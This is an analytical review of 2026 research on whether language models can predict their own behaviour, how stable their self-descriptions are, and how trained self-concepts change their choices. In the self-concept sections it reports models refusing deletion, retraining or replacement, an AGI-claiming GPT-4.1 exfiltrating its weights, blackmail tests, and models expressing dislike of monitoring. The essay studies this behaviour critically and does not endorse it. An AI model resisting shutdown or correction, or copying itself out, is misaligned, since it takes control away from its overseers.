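Asking a model about itself did change the level of its predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the items, the gap was 9 points. On tests of ability, where a high rate is good, asking about the model itself raised the prediction instead. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analyses. Still, a manager who wants a forecast could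 ask what AI agents generally do with little loss of accuracy, and would probably get a less flattering answer.

Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to +0.17. Reasoning improved the predictions that two of the three frontier models made about themselves from the exact items, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much.

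### Predicting a single answer

In their August 2026 benchmark, Zeng and colleagues asked narrower questions, such as whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer to a school maths problem, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Yet when the researchers showed each model both versions in a separate query, both predicted that their final answer would not change.

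Claude Opus 4.7 made a different kind of mistake on a problem about a 360-piece puzzle. The problem asked for the time in hours and ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five attempts. Its answers stayed the same when the instruction was removed, but all of them changed, usually to 60, when the request for hours was removed. When asked which part of the prompt most influenced its answer, the model chose the instruction, which looked the most influential but had no effect.

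The researchers selected these cases to illustrate failures, but the overall scores were also low. They measured skill as the improvement over a baseline such as always predicting the most common outcome, where 0 means no improvement and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

### Training a model to predict itself

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. They found that a model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, and took this as evidence of privileged access. Later work has reproduced the gain from training but has cast doubt on how far it extends.

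*Strangers to Themselves* repeated this kind of training on 30,000 examples. Each example showed a model a prompt and asked about its next response, such as what the second word would be. The researchers then tested the models on new categories of question and on the original task of predicting their rates of behaviour from a description.

| | Always guessing the most common answer | Single responses predicted correctly, before → after | Correlation between self-report and behaviour, before → after |
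|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

All four models became much better at predicting single responses, but hardly better at describing their general tendencies. The researchers suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to a report. In their explanation, a tendency across many situations is not present in any single pass through the network, so training can only teach the model a fact about its tendencies, which it memorises for the kinds of item it trained on. The researchers have not looked inside the models to check this hypothesis.

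They also trained each model directly on records of how often it showed particular behaviours. This improved predictions of those behaviours but also changed the behaviours themselves. On one measure of the tendency to agree, the training shifted Llama more than six times as far as DeepSeek. The trained Llama was therefore partly describing its behaviour before training, and retraining it on the new behaviour could start the cycle discussed earlier.

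Training can also make a model easier to predict without teaching it about itself. On a test of discrimination, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had started to behave more like them. The researchers credit the remaining 0.29 to self-knowledge. The trained models did not improve consistently on the other evaluations.

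Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for correctly predicting their own behaviour. They drew training examples from about 100 datasets and tested on four others. Average skill at these predictions rose in all three model families, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Training on one type of question often improved predictions on others, though unevenly. The researchers also trained models to predict how a change partway through a long agent conversation would affect a judge's score of the model's conduct. This training improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's predictions on single-prompt questions but worsened Qwen's.

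The trained models showed no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although a self-prediction advantage did appear on one type of question in the pairing of Qwen with GPT-OSS. If a more capable outside model forecasts an agent's behaviour just as well, there is less reason to train the agent to do so, especially when the training may change how it behaves.

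### Signs of access to internal states

A model with an inaccurate view of its general tendencies might still detect something about its state while it works. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested for this without asking models to describe themselves. His method borrows from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a test they are likely to fail.

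In his Delegate Game, a model first reads a record of how well a fictional teammate answered earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

Many models did this to some extent. Ackerman compared their decisions with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, after removing the influence of surface cues such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded about 0.3. When he replaced correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probabilities across the possible answers, the correlation for the best model came close to 0.5. The second test is more sensitive because a model's decisions can follow its confidence even when that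 confidence poorly predicts whether it is right.

Models also relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to hand a question to their teammate if it had a numerical answer, although they did better than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

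Models' answers vary between runs, which makes this kind of self-knowledge harder. When models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier answers to the same questions. Weaker models changed their answers more often. If a model's answer changes from one context to the next, a confidence signal from the first may not apply in the second.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message telling it that its previous answer was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have chosen. Since answers vary anyway, Ackerman compared the result with a neutral message that the earlier response had been lost:

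lift = (change rate after "wrong" − change rate after "lost") / (1 − change rate after "lost")

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after the other message, the lift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is roughly the best any model achieved.

A model could also change its answers by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or becoming more erratic. Ackerman tested these explanations on models whose token probabilities are available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these explanations could account for. Newer and larger models generally did better in both games, so current models may score higher.

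To test introspection, Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a word, added them to a model's processing during an unrelated exchange, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so the model could not have inferred it from its own text. The injections also did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

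The model failed more often than it succeeded. In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but then wrote that the ocean remained calm. Most of the successes depended on the prompt explaining the experiment. When Lindsey simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

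In another experiment, which may be more relevant to agents, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were the model's reply, then asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the activations for "bread" to the model's processing before the reply, it replied that the word was intended. The model seems to have checked the reply against its earlier activations. Such a check could help an agent notice when someone has tampered with its output during a conversation. It probably wouldn't help with a note saved in an earlier session, because the activations that led to the note would be gone.

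These results show that models have some access to their own states. This is compatible with the poor self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves*, because a model can detect an unusual activation, or its uncertainty about one question, without being able to predict how often it will give in to pushback across hundreds of conversations.

### Asking about specific intentions

Models may describe themselves poorly because researchers ask the wrong questions. Many studies use the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Even in people, correlations between these traits and particular actions rarely exceed 0.20. Researchers who use the theory of planned behaviour, from social psychology, instead ask about a specific action in a specific setting, and people's stated intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47.

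*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 11 models and four tasks. In each task, a model answered a questionnaire and then made choices, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. The table shows the correlation between a model's choices and its answers to the more specific questions.

| | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
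|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Agreeing with a group that is wrong | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The first three tasks averaged +0.40 within a conversation, similar to the figure for people. No Big Five trait exceeded +0.07 on those tasks. The researchers expected a different result on the implicit bias task, because it measures responses that people do not fully control. Models did report stronger intentions to avoid bias in the same settings where their responses were more stereotyped. Including this task lowers the average to +0.25.

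These correlations measure something different from those in *Strangers to Themselves*. That study compared a model's behaviour across situations, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues compared the same model under different temperatures, random seeds and prompts. A model's account of itself could track small changes in its settings and still not identify which situations bring out its worst behaviour.

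The results also depend heavily on whether the model can read its earlier answers. Its self-reports about agreeing with a wrong group were fairly consistent whether or not it could read them (a correlation of +0.59), but its behaviour was not (−0.02). The researchers conclude that the stated intention shaped the behaviour while it remained in the conversation. An agent might therefore become easier to forecast simply because it can still read an intention it wrote down, like the self-fulfilling forecasts discussed earlier.

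Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had reliably positive correlations between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Giving models a character to play made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of cases, but it did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

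### Do the answers stay the same?

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested how much models' questionnaire answers vary. Using their framework, PERSIST, they gave more than two dozen models two standard personality questionnaires, with ratings from 1 to 5. In the main test, they set the temperature to zero and asked the same questions in 250 different orders. They asked the questions one at a time and left earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

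Changing only the order shifted the scores. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for individual questions. A model that gives the answer 4 in nine of ten runs and 3 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this variation is noticeable but not dramatic. Rewriting the questions to suit language models made no significant difference, so the variation did not arise only because the original questions ask about human experiences.

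Question order matters because the model rereads its earlier answers before each response, and a different order changes which answers those are. In a separate comparison using paraphrased questions, keeping the conversation history made the 19 smaller models more variable and the four largest less variable. This suggests that access to its own earlier answers can make a capable model more consistent and a weaker one less so, though four models are too few to establish at what size the effect reverses. Assigning a Buddhist monk persona reduced variability, while assigning a persona with schizophrenia increased it.

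Step-by-step reasoning usually made the ratings vary more. Variability rose with the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and it was higher with reasoning than without in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude comparisons. But most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models became more confident in each rating. Tosato and colleagues measured confidence with perplexity, which for a single rating is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it.

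A hypothetical example shows how reasoning can lower perplexity while raising the standard deviation. Suppose that without reasoning, a model rates itself 3 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. The standard deviation is 0.4 and the average perplexity is 2. With reasoning, the model reaches a 2 in half of its runs and a 4 in the other half, and then gives that rating with certainty. The perplexity falls to 1, its lowest possible value, but the standard deviation rises to 1. The random choices now occur while the model writes its reasoning, which then determines the rating.

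The researchers give a similar explanation, that models produce different justifications in different runs and so reach different conclusions. This explanation also fits the finding by Hägele and colleagues that variance made up a larger share of error as models reasoned longer. The researchers ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at zero, so the result mixes the effects of random sampling and question order. A model's confidence in its self-description is not a reliable sign that it would give the same description again.

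Other studies have found much steadier answers. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave four models and two agent systems a personality questionnaire five times under neutral conditions, and the scores barely changed. They then told the systems to imagine being in a place such as a bar or an office, or having gone through an event such as a divorce or losing a job. In several imagined places, the conscientiousness score of agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen software fell by almost 20 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. The score of GPT-4o-mini, the model inside those agents, typically fell by only about 2 points when the model was tested alone. But the prompts told the systems to take the imagined situation into account, so some of the change may come from following instructions rather than from instability.

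In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play characters with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model described a working day and filled in a symptom questionnaire in 50 separate conversations for each combination of character and prompt. The assigned character explained 92.3% of the variance in the self-reports, and differences between otherwise identical conversations explained 6.8%.

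That percentage is small partly because the characters differed so much, with average scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 out of 36. If the averages had been half as far apart, the same differences between conversations would have accounted for about 22% of the variance. The standard deviations within each character ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 points, or 4% to 11% of the scale. In PERSIST, a standard deviation of 0.3 is 7.5% of the range from 1 to 5. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the first are for totals over 12 questions and the second is for single questions, but the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

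Most of the remaining difference in results comes from what the researchers varied. Models give similar answers when they repeat a questionnaire under the same conditions, especially if the prompt tells them what character to play. Their answers shift when the preceding text changes, whether through earlier answers, an imagined event or their own reasoning. Agents on long tasks constantly add to the text they read, so the less steady results are probably the better guide to their behaviour.

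Incidental wording can change a model's self-report even when nothing relevant has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave agents built on four frontier models the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. The agents had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool was described as clearing accumulated "processing strain" but did nothing to help with the task. After using it, agents lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had a smaller effect.

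The tool's description alone produced the full drop, even when the tool's response was neutral. Telling agents to base their ratings only on task progress did not remove the effect in two of the four models. Szeider notes that the ratings might accurately follow some internal state that the wording had changed. Either way, they were a poor guide to how the task was going. Some agents score their own progress to decide when to change course. If wording affected those scores in the same way, a reassuring tool description could keep an agent on a failing plan.

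In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad changed the activations of three open models and asked them to report on the resulting states, which resembled emotions. When the prompt included examples from a different change, the reports shifted towards the answers for that change. The shift was smaller when the question was explicitly tied to the change that had actually occurred. A correct report may therefore depend more on helpful examples than on the state it describes.

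### Steady descriptions of changing behaviour

Tosato and colleagues found that models' personality ratings on questionnaires were unstable, but this does not show that models act inconsistently, for example by approving a refund one day and refusing it the next. As noted earlier, a stable self-description does not guarantee stable behaviour either.

In the ADHD study, for example, three language models rated the symptoms in each model's writing without seeing the assigned characters. Their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts. Models with no assigned character reported an average symptom score of 14.7 out of 36 on the questionnaire, but the raters gave their writing only 2.2.

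Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also followed models through 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner. Between the sixth turn and the last, the self-reported score of the high-symptom characters rose by 0.2 points, while the raters' score fell by 3.5. Someone who relied only on the self-report questionnaire would have missed this decline. The raters' score fell most for GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the raters agreed with each other less as the conversations went on. The ratings may also understate the decline in later turns, because each one covered the whole conversation up to that point.

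## Does changing what a model takes itself to be change how it acts?

Even a false self-description can change what a model does. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this with a very basic claim about what the word "I" refers to.

Suppose an operator asks a model to approve the deletion of the file that holds its weights. If the model takes itself to be that file, deletion would end it, but if it takes itself to be the goal it is working towards, it would lose nothing as long as some other system pursued the same goal. Models with these different self-models might therefore respond differently, even if nobody had taught either of them an opinion about deletion.

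### Five meanings of "I"

Hao and Ho trained models on five definitions of the self:

| Self-concept | What "I" refers to | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | This exact set of trained parameters | When no copy exists anywhere |
| Instance | This running process and the text it is working with | When the process stops, even if someone saves the text |
| Family | The whole series of related models | When the series has no members left |
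| Goal | The outcome the model is working towards | When no system pursues it |
| Preference | The model's stable dispositions | When nothing has them any more |

The researchers prepared 1,200 questions about identity for each definition, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers that followed the definition. Another model checked that no answer stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, or claimed consciousness. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each of five open-weight models on each set of answers, giving 25 trained versions to compare with the five originals.

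In the main test, the model is checking records for an operator, who proposes to end one aspect of its deployment by replacing the parameters and deleting every old copy, restarting the process, retiring the whole model series, or swapping the model's goal or preferences for different ones. The model is told that both options meet the team's requirements and is left to approve or decline the proposal. Each version of the model answered each scenario 64 times.

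Hao and Ho report that every self-concept made models more protective of the thing they identified with. Compared with the untrained models, the rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running instance, 27 for the family, 8 for goals and 24 for preferences. Resistance to other changes fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the training did not make models more resistant to change in general.

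The results for individual models in the paper's appendix don't match those increases. The table shows the average rejection rates from those individual results. For each trained version, the change that would end what it takes itself to be is in bold.

| | Replace parameters | Restart process | Retire series | Replace goal | Replace preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53% | 29% | 39% | 69% | 97% |
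| Weights | **71%** | 11% | 52% | 52% | 74% |
| Instance | 59% | **62%** | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Family | 5% | 3% | **82%** | 33% | 41% |
| Goal | 11% | 4% | 38% | **69%** | 64% |
| Preference | 23% | 9% | 71% | 76% | **91%** |

By these figures, resistance rose by 18 points for weights, 32 for the instance and 43 for the family. It stayed level for goals and fell by 6 points for preferences. The published increases are much closer to the gap between each version and the average of the other four trained versions, which is 47, 55, 24, 8 and 24 points. The paper may have labelled one comparison as the other.

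The preference result is easy to explain because the untrained models already declined to have their preferences replaced 97% of the time, so the rate could hardly rise. The goal result depends heavily on GPT-OSS-120B, which refused to answer most of these questions before training, giving a decision on its goal in only 9 of 64 attempts. Among the other four models, goal training raised resistance by 15.5 points.

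The effect is also less selective than the headline result suggests. Models trained to identify with their running process or their preferences became 33 points more likely to oppose retiring the model series, although the series isn't part of either definition of self.

A second scenario gives clearer support. The models chose three of six things to carry over to a new deployment and ranked them. Training on the weights definition raised the share of answers that ranked the parameters first from 5% to 90%. Training on the instance definition raised the share that ranked the conversation history and stored memories first from 22% to 57%. Models trained on the family definition almost never chose an archive of old checkpoints. But when Hao and Ho reworded that option to mean the model series itself, these models ranked it first 63% of the time, compared with 8% for the untrained models.

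Hao and Ho count 72 of 75 comparisons across the two scenarios as moving in the predicted direction. In their appendix, only 54 do, while 13 move the other way and 8 don't change. This is still good evidence that a plain statement about identity can change a model's choices, at least when it identifies the model with its weights, the instance or the family. The training data supplied the premise that a certain event ends the model, and the models had probably already learned from human writing that an agent usually avoids its own end.

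### Approving one's own replacement

People have one body and one stream of experience, but the same weights can run on many machines, and many systems can pursue the same goal. Hao and Ho asked each model whether an identical deployment, running separately, was itself or a different individual. They also asked whether it would approve a plan to shut it down, delete its parameters and hand its work to a substitute. The substitute was the identical deployment in one version and a model from a different series in the other.

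| | Calls an identical copy itself | Approves replacement by the copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The models trained to identify with their weights usually refused to have their parameters deleted in the first test but usually approved it in this one. By their definition, they end only when no copy of the parameters exists anywhere, and here the substitute has a copy. The models trained to identify with one running process declined both plans, because for them the shutdown is the end whoever takes over.

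The agent's assigned goal is to check records, and a copy would check them equally well, so approving replacement by a copy is not self-undermining in the sense used here, even though it may look like self-destruction. Approval is also consistent with what the model takes itself to be. The refusals are more concerning. They do no harm in this scenario, since either arrangement meets the requirements, but if an operator wanted to replace an agent because it kept making mistakes, a refusal would protect the agent and leave its task done badly.

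The same models also became more willing, on average, to approve copies of their own deployments. The operator proposed to duplicate the model's deployment in a place that already had a working system, so the copy would serve no purpose. Average approval rose from 15% in untrained models to between 42% and 53% for the weights, family, goal and preference versions. Approval rose from almost nothing in four of the five base models, but in Gemma it fell from 69% to 12% or less. Approval for copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from zero to between 16% and 29%, so part of the change was greater tolerance of copying in general.

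Hao and Ho then had the models configure a successor. Untrained models chose a successor that takes its instructions from the operator 96% of the time. After training on the family, goal or preference definition, models chose this option 41% to 46% of the time, and 43% to 48% of the time they chose to train the successor to see itself as their continuation. Hao and Ho describe the second choice as going against the operator's instruction, although the operator in the scenario gives no instruction about whom the successor should obey, and the continuation option doesn't mention obedience.

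When the old deployment was the last holder of its goal, preferences or lineage, models trained on these definitions passed that attribute on to the successor at least 94% of the time. Untrained models did the same with their preferences 98% of the time. When three of the trained models configured a successor for an unrelated deployment, they kept that deployment's attribute in about 87% of answers. Much of the behaviour may therefore be a general habit of leaving existing settings as they are, rather than an attempt by the models to reproduce themselves.

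### Different choices, but not steadier ones

None of these results measures whether a self-concept makes a model more consistent. In the restart scenario, training on the instance definition raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rejection rate from 0% to 90%. This changed its average choice a great deal, but it also increased its run-to-run variance from 0 to 0.09. The same training raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's rejection rate from 40% to 95%, and its variance fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The variance rose in the other three models.

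Each version answered every scenario 64 times, so the appendix allows a rough check of how repeatable the answers were across the whole experiment. The average variance in approving or declining was about 0.12 for untrained models and 0.14 for trained ones. Without GPT-OSS-120B, whose untrained version rarely gave a decision, it was about 0.13 for both. The researchers swapped the order of the options in half of the runs, so some of this variance may reflect sensitivity to order. Still, these figures show no sign that a definite self-concept made the models' answers more repeatable.

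Training models on a self-concept may have made them easier to predict for someone who didn't know which model was answering. Before training, the models' approval of being replaced by an identical copy ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 38 points between models. After training, the standard deviation was between 8 and 22 points, depending on the self-concept. The spread decreased similarly for replacement by an unrelated model. An observer who knew only that a model had learned to identify with its goal could predict with some confidence that it would let a copy take over. Some convergence is unsurprising, since all five models learned from the same answers.

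Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so nobody knows whether a second training run on the same data would produce the same choices. That matters to a developer who hopes to use a self-concept to make behaviour predictable. The models also only picked options in short hypothetical scenarios, and the researchers did not test their actual behaviour. What a model says it would do can be a poor guide to what it does in a separate conversation.

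### Claims about consciousness, feelings and intelligence

Other researchers have trained models to make claims about what they are like, without specifying what "I" refers to. Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarises how these models then expressed sadness about shutdown, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for lasting memory and autonomy, although the training text contained none of these attitudes. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models. The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks.

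Chua and colleagues relied mainly on what models said about themselves. Hao and Ho's models changed their choices without claiming to be conscious, so this kind of effect doesn't require such a claim. It also isn't clear from either experiment how far the stated attitudes would affect ordinary work.

Ishikawa and colleagues looked directly for effects on ordinary work. They used reinforcement learning to encourage five small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. The training questions included whether the model feared death or wanted to continue existing. The original model scored the answers, and training favoured the more human-like ones.

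Almost any extra training can damage a model's other abilities. To separate that damage from the effect of the new self-description, the researchers trained a second set of models with the sign of the reward reversed, which made them colder and more machine-like. They used the same five random seeds for both sets and compared the results in pairs, which is a stronger design than a single comparison with an untrained model.

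The differences were small and went in both directions. The human-like versions of all five models scored lower on TruthfulQA, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. They answered correctly more often when a user offered an opinion, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. On a test of social bias, they did worse when the text left the answer open and better when it supplied the necessary information. Scores on reasoning, planning and long-text tests showed no consistent pattern.

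The closest measure of steadiness is how often a model changed its answer when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The human-like versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B changed their answers more often, by 1.6 and 2.9 points respectively. The three Qwen models showed no clear difference. The training had included questions about whether the model felt resistant when someone rejected its opinion, so a model can learn to describe itself as resistant to change without holding its answers more firmly.

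This measure doesn't capture run-to-run variance, because the challenge changes the situation. Changing an answer can also be an improvement if the first answer was wrong. Since the comparison is with reverse-trained models, the difference could come from the machine-like versions becoming more stubborn.

*What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* (Rivera and Africa, 2026) studied models' actions instead of their stated views. The researchers trained three models to claim to be AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and trained control versions to deny it. Each training set had 600 answers about identity, which the researchers checked for any mention of resisting shutdown, escaping or evading oversight. The models then worked with tools in ten scenarios, twice each, while another model tried to provoke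 harmful behaviour.

GPT-4.1's behaviour clearly changed. Its average score for concerning behaviour was 5.35 when it claimed to be AGI and 3.90 in the control version. In one scenario, the model discovered that its developers were about to retrain it and that it could send out its own weights. The AGI-claiming version sent them to an external server in both runs, while neither the control nor the original model did. Two runs are weak evidence of consistency, because a model that did this only half the time would do it in both runs a quarter of the time.

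In Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the differences between the AGI and control versions were too small to distinguish from chance, partly because the controls also behaved badly. Training models to claim superhuman intelligence had mixed effects. As in Hao and Ho's experiment, each version was trained only once.

In a separate test of whether models would resort to blackmail, GPT-4.1 did so much less often after the control training, which taught it to deny being AGI, than before any training. The control therefore apparently changed behaviour too. A commenter on the post suggested that a model trained to boast about its status may learn to act like a boastful or dishonest character, whatever it "believes" about its intelligence. Africa and Rivera also allow that the model may be playing a role. The distinction between a role and a belief matters for forecasting an agent's behaviour when the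 role appears only in response to a particular style of question.

### Identities assigned in a prompt

A developer can also assign an identity without any training, by writing it into the model's instructions. Hao and Ho built partly on *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026), which argues that where a model draws the boundary of its self can affect its behaviour as much as its goals do. That project tested models' behaviour and also asked which identities they preferred. A model received one description of itself, read several alternatives, and rated how it would feel about switching to each.

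Across 15 models, descriptions that located the self in the weights or in a stable character averaged about +0.6 on a scale from −2 to +2. A version of the weights description with added contradictions, such as that other instances are both fully the model and entirely separate from it, averaged −1.7. Paraphrasing the weights description made almost no difference, so the models were responding to its meaning and not just its wording.

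Models also tended to keep whatever coherent identity they already had. In a related test with 13 models, they chose their current identity as their favourite in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the identity. When the prompt gave them only a name and the role of AI assistant, they preferred to switch identities in 84% of trials. This is some evidence that a fuller self-concept is more stable than a thin one.

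Contradictory identities can also be stable. A follow-up experiment gave five models incoherent versions of several identities, and in 36 of 48 setups the assigned incoherent identity received the highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this result because they preferred their assigned identity in every setup. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed them but sometimes explained them away, for instance as signs of real uncertainty. Coherent versions still did better than incoherent ones on average.

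"Stable" here means only that a model would keep its description of itself. Suppose an agent's instructions say both that notes from earlier sessions are its own commitments and that an unrelated person wrote them. The agent might endorse this description every time and still keep a promise in the notes on one run and ignore it on the next. The rating experiments did not test this, because the models did not act on the identities they endorsed.

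### Should a developer give a model a settled identity?

Anthropic has made the most explicit case for giving a model an identity. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company cared about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being" partly because they might affect its judgement and safety. In a version of the text on its website, Anthropic writes, "On balance, we should lean into Claude having an identity," and adds that a positive and stable identity makes behaviour "predictable and well-reasoned".

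The argument for making a model secure is mostly an analogy with people. Someone who is anxious about failing often behaves worse than someone who is secure, because fear distorts judgement. A model that has absorbed human fears about death or failure might act on those fears instead of thinking clearly. Anthropic also hopes that a secure model will be harder to manipulate when a user insists that its "true self" is different. Anthropic wants this security to come from Claude's relationship with its values, so Claude can remain uncertain about whether it is conscious.

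Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious and that developers must not train them to act as though they were. He thinks a model that learns it may be conscious, and that people may owe it care, will come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections. He writes that controlling such a system "may well be impossible".

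The experiments give Suleyman's argument some support. Chua and colleagues' models expressed dislike of monitoring and shutdown after being trained to claim consciousness, and GPT-4.1 took more harmful actions after being trained to claim that it was AGI. But the models that claimed consciousness remained cooperative on practical tasks, and the small models in Ishikawa and colleagues' experiment changed only slightly. None of these results comes close to showing that control would be impossible. They also don't test Anthropic's approach, which is to tell a model that its status is uncertain rather than train it to claim that it is conscious.

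Removing all talk of consciousness would not stop a model's self-concept from affecting how it acts. The statement "I am my weights" is the kind of mechanical description Suleyman wants, yet it made models more likely to refuse the deletion of those weights. Leaving the self undefined may not help, because a model can still pick up a self-concept from the rest of its training, as Hao and Ho point out. Training a model to call itself a hollow tool also gives it a self-concept, and the developer would have to test the effects of that too.

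Anthropic's prediction about stability has even less direct evidence. Of the self-concepts that Hao and Ho tested, the preference definition is the closest to an identity based on values. Models trained on that definition approved replacement by an unrelated model 13% of the time, down from 58% before training. If an identity based on values had the same effect in practice, it might make a model's behaviour more predictable and the model harder to replace.

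Anthropic and Suleyman could therefore both be right. A model that declines to be replaced in every run is easy to predict, but it is a serious problem for an operator who needs to replace it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tries to prevent this by pairing the identity with explicit commitments. It asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to correct, retrain or shut it down, to behave consistently whether or not anyone is watching, and to try to predict its own behaviour accurately. Hao and Ho deliberately left such commitments out of their training data, so their results show what a self-concept does without them. They could add examples of accepting correction to the preference training, repeat the training with several seeds, and check whether the refusals disappear and the answers vary less from run to run.

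## Does talk about its own nature pull a model out of character?

A model's account of itself can also change during a conversation, without any new training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, a different character might emerge when a user keeps asking a model what it really is, or when an agent reflects on its own nature.

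### Measuring distance from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked out how to measure this from a model's activations. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

1. They told the model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers in each role.
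2. Another model judged how fully each answer took on the role.
3. They averaged the activations for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions.
4. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the ordinary answers.

The result is a direction that points from role-playing towards the usual assistant. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (6, 2) in ordinary answers and (2, −1) in roles. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.8, 0.6). An answer's position on the axis is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v. The ordinary average is at 6 and the role average is at 1. A new answer with activations (3, 2) is at 3.6, about halfway between them.

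Subtracting two averages always gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this one was meaningful. They searched separately for the direction along which the roles differed most, and it was similar to the axis in all three models. They also pushed the models' activations along the axis. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally said it was Qwen. Pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

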